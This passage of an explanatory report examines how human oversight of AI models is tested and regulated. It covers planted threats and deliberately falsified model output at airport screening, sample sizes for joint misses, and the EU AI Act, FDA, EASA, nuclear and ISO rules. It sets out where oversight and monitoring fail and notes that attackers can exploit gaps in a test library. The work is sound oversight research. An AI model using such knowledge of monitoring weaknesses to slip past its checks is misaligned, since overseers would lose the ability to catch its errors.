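| Model alone | Nothing | The model's misses and false alarms on the same images |
| Normal working | The bag and the model's real output | How well the two do together |
| Model deliberately wrong | A threat with the model's mark removed, or a harmless object with a mark added | Whether screeners follow the model's errors |

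The same screener should not see the same image twice within a short time, so testers would randomly assign the versions to different screeners. The software must also insert the threat before the model analyses the image. Otherwise the model cannot find the threat, and the test covers only the screener.

With separate results for the screener and the model on each image, testers can count the misses of each and the misses they share. These invented results come from 300 planted threats:

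| | Model detects | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener detects | 225 | 15 | 240 |
| Screener misses | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The screeners miss 20% of the threats and the model misses 10%. If their errors were independent, about 6 of the 300 threats would get past both, but 15 do. The screeners miss half of the threats the model misses, so their overall detection rate of 80% greatly overstates how well they work as a backup. The 9 extra joint misses are the covariance from the earlier formula, expressed as a count.

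If the airport searched every bag flagged by either the screener or the model, it would miss only the 15 threats that both missed. In practice, screeners may assume a bag is safe because the model hasn't marked it, so the airport also needs trials in which the model's output is deliberately wrong. In the table, screeners working alone miss 45 of the 270 threats that the model detects, or 17%. Suppose testers remove the model's marks from 100 such threats, and screeners who expect the model's help miss 30 of them. The images are no harder than before, so the rise from 17% to 30% would come from relying on the model.

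Removing a mark is harmless at an airport because the planted threat exists only on the screen. A hospital would need stored cases with known outcomes, and a power plant could use a simulator, as Casner and colleagues did when they disabled the cockpit warnings. Such trials should be a small part of ordinary work or take place in separate sessions. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it. Planting more threats does not create that problem, as long as the model responds to them as it would to real ones.

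Gan and Gan suggest another comparison. In their model, screeners who detect 50% of threats alone and a checker that detects 80% alone should together detect about 91%, each with false alarms on 5% of clean bags. If the pair does worse, either their evidence overlaps or the screeners are not making full use of the checker. The comparison works properly only if the checker reports a graded score, because a pass or fail result discards some of its evidence. Retesting the checker on new images can also reveal a loss of accuracy before anyone notices a failure.

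### How many planted cases a test needs

A test in which no threat gets past both the screener and the model does not prove that none ever will. If the true rate of joint misses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%, and it is roughly 3/n. With no joint miss in 300 cases, the bound is therefore about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a joint miss, and every miss raises the number required:

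| Joint misses in the test | Cases needed for a bound of 1% | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

If the software inserts one threat into every 100 bags, planting 3,000 threats takes 300,000 bags. Fifty screeners could share that work at 6,000 bags each, but the result would then apply to the group as a whole. Each screener would be shown only 60 threats, and a perfect score on 60 is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 5%, so one weak screener could go unnoticed. Repeated images also provide less evidence than new ones. If the 3,000 threats come from a library of 100 pictures, the test gives little indication of whether screeners would catch a weapon that looks like none of them.

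Rare model failures cause a similar shortage. In the invented results, the model missed only 30 threats. The screeners succeeded on 50% of those, but their true success rate could easily be between about 31% and 69%. Planting 100 such failures would narrow the range to about 40–60%.

Measuring whether a skill is fading takes still more cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. For reviewers who detect 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives a range of about 31% to 69% for the detection rate. Using 400 clean cases would narrow the range to about 38% to 62%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. In their illustration, even this range is too wide to show the loss of skill over one period. An organisation would have to pool results from many people or compare tests taken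 much further apart.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

These calculations assume that the planted cases are like the real ones, and a large test does not correct for cases that are too easy. In the earlier example of easy and hard problems, the human and machine both missed 0.1% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or about 3.1% overall. If testers planted 300 easy errors, there would be a 74% chance of no joint misses, in which case they would report an upper bound of 1%, about a third of the true rate. If 30 of the 300 were hard, they should expect about nine joint misses.

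Testers tend to plant errors they can think of, which the model's designers and the staff's trainers probably thought of too. Gan and Gan therefore treat a seeded test as a measure of how well people detect only the kinds of error planted. Real failures are better test cases, and Alberdi and colleagues used them when they tested readers on mammograms that a detection aid had got wrong. An airport could add to its library of test images every weapon found after passing a checkpoint, and a hospital could add every tumour that both the radiologist and the software missed. If people detect these cases less often than invented ones, the test has been too easy.

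Planted errors can also change how people work. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees is a planted image. These images may therefore keep screeners more alert than they would be if they almost never found a threat. This helps as long as the planting continues, but a score from a session with a threat in every tenth bag would overstate how well the same screeners do when threats are almost absent. Testers can check for this by varying how often they plant threats.

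An inserted image tests only the work done at the screen. Airports can also send a tester through the checkpoint with a real object, to see whether a colleague would find a weapon when searching the bag by hand and whether a screener would hesitate to stop a long queue. A power plant could similarly detach a sensor or attach a wrong label in a safe part of the system, and see whether the error reaches someone who corrects it.

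No test can include faults that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge recommended that training for such faults teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Attackers are even harder to prepare for, because someone who learns what the library contains can choose a weapon that is not in it, or wait until the automated checker is out of service.

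## What laws, regulators and standards require

Laws and official guidance on AI usually require a person to oversee the system but seldom require that person to have independent evidence. A rule can give operators the authority to overrule a model, an explanation of its output, or evidence that does not pass through the model. Operators with authority and an explanation but no independent evidence are allowed to reject a wrong conclusion but often have no good way to tell that it is wrong.

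### Advice for industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment in places such as dams and water-treatment plants. The guidance comes close to recommending that operators have a second, independent way to check AI output. It suggests training staff to compare the output with alternative sensors and to know what to do if it is invalid.

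This advice covers training, not installing a second sensor, keeping that sensor's readings out of the model, or taking a reading before acting on an alarm. If a plant feeds every installed sensor into its model, staff will have only their own senses and portable instruments as separate evidence.

The agencies are firmer about large language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants because they can produce plausible but false information. An operator could still use one to summarise alarms before making a decision. If the summary left out an important alarm, the operator would still be making the decision, but without the information needed to make it well. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI in general may miss safety information that the AI has missed.

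The agencies' advice on oversight depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it directly alters the control logic, a problem may escalate before anyone notices. For such systems, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, changes of state or the output of alternative sensors to trigger human intervention. A second sensor used this way could alert the operator to a disagreement even if nobody had chosen to check it.

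However, the agencies' worked example of monitoring includes no such sensor. A model recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and a statistical program looks for unusual values in its predictions. The plant also uses dashboards, logs, security tests and network controls, but none of these measures takes a separate reading from the equipment. The statistical program might flag an absurd forecast, but it would miss a wrong one that looked ordinary.

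The guidance also recommends that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching when the AI performs too poorly. To apply such a threshold, a plant must know how often the AI is wrong, which again requires evidence from outside the model. Manual control also requires people who can still operate the plant. The agencies expect human oversight to keep staff trained, but Bainbridge's work suggests that people who only monitor a process lose the skills they need to take it over. Unlike the rules for pilots and reactor operators, the guidance sets no minimum amount of practice.

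Everything in the document is voluntary. The agencies note that current AI standards are broadly written for office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The company that supplies a system can build in the oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

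- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 gives people authority to overrule the machine and some help in understanding it, but it doesn't expressly require separate evidence. A regulator could argue that the word "effectively" implies such evidence in some cases, since oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For example, a control-room engineer whose only information about gas leaks comes from the model can hardly detect a leak the model has missed. A supplier could answer that the article lists what overseers must be able to do and doesn't mention a second source.

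The provision on automation bias requires only that people be enabled "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. A supplier might try to meet this with a training course or a warning on the screen, but such a course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button halts the system, but finding out whether operators would press it at the right moment requires something like a test with deliberately planted errors.

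The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) of a mistaken belief, among both the organisations using automated decision-making (ADM) systems and the people affected, that human operators will inevitably detect anomalies. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) includes questions on whether an organisation measures its oversight, for example by the share of errors people detect or how often they override the system, and whether more than one person checks high-stakes decisions.

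The share of errors that overseers detect is a much better measure than the number of times they override the model. If a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and its overseers override it 20 times, they may have caught every error, or they may have rejected 20 correct answers and caught none. Calculating the share detected requires tests with deliberately planted errors or cases with known outcomes.

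None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported both new dates in July 2026.

### Two people confirming one match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the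 exception may remove the second check where an error would do great harm.

Where the rule does apply, the two people may still share most of their evidence. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the person operating the system. If both compare the camera image with the database photograph, they rely on the same two pictures as the software. They can catch an obviously wrong match, but a blurred image or a mislabelled photograph could mislead them as well as the software.

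Lookalikes are a particular problem because the software selects people who resemble the image. Suppose 10% of wrong matches are close lookalikes. Each checker confirms 64% of those and 4% of the other wrong matches, or 10% overall. If the checkers' errors were independent, both would confirm 1% of wrong matches. Because they find the same faces difficult, both confirm 4.2%, even if neither knows the other's answer. If half of the wrong matches were lookalikes, each checker would confirm 34% and both would confirm about 21%.

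The second person still helps in both examples, but much less than people might expect from the rule's wording. The article doesn't define "separately". An organisation could take it to mean that each person must reach a verdict without seeing the other's, or only that each must click a button. The organisation could make the two judgments more independent by showing each checker the camera image beside several similar faces, without revealing which one the software had chosen. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the pictures, it would need something such as a fingerprint, an identity document or proof that the person was elsewhere at the time.

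### The US test for clinical software

In the United States, a similar phrase determines whether some medical software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January 2026. Under a law passed in 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

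1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes mammograms, chest X-rays or electrocardiograms fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how well its output is explained. The fourth criterion therefore matters mainly for software that works from patient records, test results and medical literature.

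In this test, "independently" describes how the physician reasons. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the input data, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and how developers validated it, and give the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. This information describes the software and its inputs, so it is mostly an explanation.

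The legal test can sometimes lead the physician to independent evidence. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details to list treatments for kidney failure according to practice guidelines. A physician can open the guidelines to check whether they support a listed treatment. Because the guidelines did not come from the software, this is a separate check on the step from diagnosis to treatment, but it does not check the diagnosis or the laboratory results. If the laboratory had swapped two patients' blood samples and both results looked normal, the physician and the software would apply the guidelines correctly to the wrong data. A new blood sample could reveal the mistake, but the legal test does not require one.

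The test also doesn't require developers to show that physicians reject wrong recommendations. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can properly review the basis for a recommendation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps on X-rays did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Software that analyzes X-rays would be a device anyway, but the result is a reason to doubt that access to an explanation is enough.

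When time is short, the FDA does not accept that a physician can review the basis at all. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. The FDA reasons that physicians are unlikely to have time for the review, and that automation bias increases when they must act urgently. It gives pairs of examples that differ mainly in timing:

| Software outside the focus of device oversight | Similar software that remains under it |
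|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

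The examples in the left-hand column each give a single recommendation or estimate. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington notes that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time-critical". A developer whose software predicts an event within a week cannot tell from the examples whether the software counts as time-critical.

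Keeping urgent software under device rules subjects it to more oversight, but does not give the physician a second source to check it against. Missile-warning officers face the same shortage of time and deal with it by having another kind of sensor already running. A hospital could similarly use a separate bedside monitor, but the four criteria do not require one. The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet them is not binding, so developers may use other methods.

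### Aviation

EASA's current approach comes closer to giving developers a reason to provide independent checks. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool used by an approved organisation, such as a manufacturer or maintenance company, may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It also proposed that if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

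A maintenance company could then choose between proving that a crack-detection tool is reliable and having inspectors check every part by another method. This gives the company a motive to describe a weak check as independent. The paper does not define "independently". An inspector who looks at the images the tool has marked might count, even though the images could mislead both the tool and the inspector, and the marks could mislead the inspector. For the exemption to be safe, EASA would need to ask what the check shares with the tool and how often they fail together.

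EASA also writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Its specifications for large aeroplanes already require equipment, as far as practicable, to help flight crews manage their errors. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning (Concept Paper Issue 02) covers cases where AI replaces one of two people who check each other's work. The company would have to review its procedures to make sure that cross-checking remained at least as effective as before.

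That comparison has to cover the pair, because the AI's own accuracy could be misleading. Suppose two pilots each miss 10% of a certain kind of problem, and the second misses 30% of those the first misses, so together they miss 3%. An AI that misses 4% then replaces one of them. If the remaining pilot misses 80% of the problems the AI misses, the new pair will miss 3.2%, slightly more than before, even though the AI misses fewer than half as many problems as the pilot it replaced.

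The concept paper also warns that people may forget to look up relevant information because they believe the AI "has it covered". Similarly, some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

These texts are guidance and proposals. Issue 02 was meant to help companies prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and EASA says it is not definitive. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual fields of aviation.

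In June 2026, EASA published a draft of Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. In those cases, a pilot could not check the analysis by looking out of the window, so designers would have to provide separate evidence in another form.

### Separate channels in nuclear power and industrial safety

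Nuclear regulators required separate equipment long before they considered AI. A 1984 US rule requires pressurised-water reactors to have equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down automatically when it should. This equipment must differ in design from the normal shutdown system and be independent of it from the sensor's output onwards. The rule protects against a fault in the shutdown electronics, but both systems may use the same sensor, and a false reading from it could defeat both.

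In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. It proposes considering how serious an AI system's failure would be and how much the system does without human intervention. Its shared principles create no new legal duties, so each country's own safety rules continue to apply.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address AI in functional safety for industry in general in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a device that stops a generator when vibration reaches a fixed limit. The report covers AI inside such a safety function, AI used to design one, and safety functions without AI that protect equipment controlled by AI. A protection system without AI can work separately from the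 AI, and engineers can test it against a written specification.

A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is being prepared in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. The proposed scope of the guidance also includes safety functions "based on conventional technology" that ensure the safety of a system that uses AI. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Neither document is a law, though a regulator or customer could require a company to follow a standard.

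Such a channel can protect against some of the model's misses, but it does little to confirm or reject the model's early alarms. If the model misses bearing damage, a fixed vibration limit may stop the generator before the rotor breaks. But if the model predicts that the bearing will fail in 30 days, vibration will probably still be below the limit, and the operator will not know whether to replace the bearing. The channel protects less if it shares the model's sensor, because a loose cable could cause an error in the model's output and also prevent the limit from stopping the generator.

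### Requirements, legal force and gaps

| Text | What it requires or recommends | Legal force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational technology guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC | Training to validate AI output with other sensors, and a way back to non-AI control | Voluntary | No duty to install a second sensor or consult it |
| Article 14, general rule | People able to interpret, overrule and stop a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | No express requirement for separate evidence |
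| Article 14, biometric matches | Separate confirmation by two people | Binding from December 2027, with exceptions | Both people may judge the same images |
| US test for clinical software | A professional able to review the basis of a recommendation | The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance is not binding | The basis may contain the same wrong data, and "time-critical" has no definition |
| EASA's conference paper | Qualification of AI tools unless someone fully and independently verifies their output | Proposed approach | No definition of independent verification |
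| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Cross-checking at least as effective after AI replaces a person | Guidance until formal rules exist | Companies need data on how often the person and the AI fail together |
| US reactor rule of 1984 | Different equipment to act if the reactor fails to shut down | Binding regulation | Both systems may use the same sensor |
| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | Attention to the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy | None of its own | Leaves specific requirements to national rules |
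| TR 5469 and TS 22440 from ISO/IEC | Cover safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment | Not law, and TS 22440 was still in preparation in April 2026 | Such a function may prevent harm without testing the model's conclusion |
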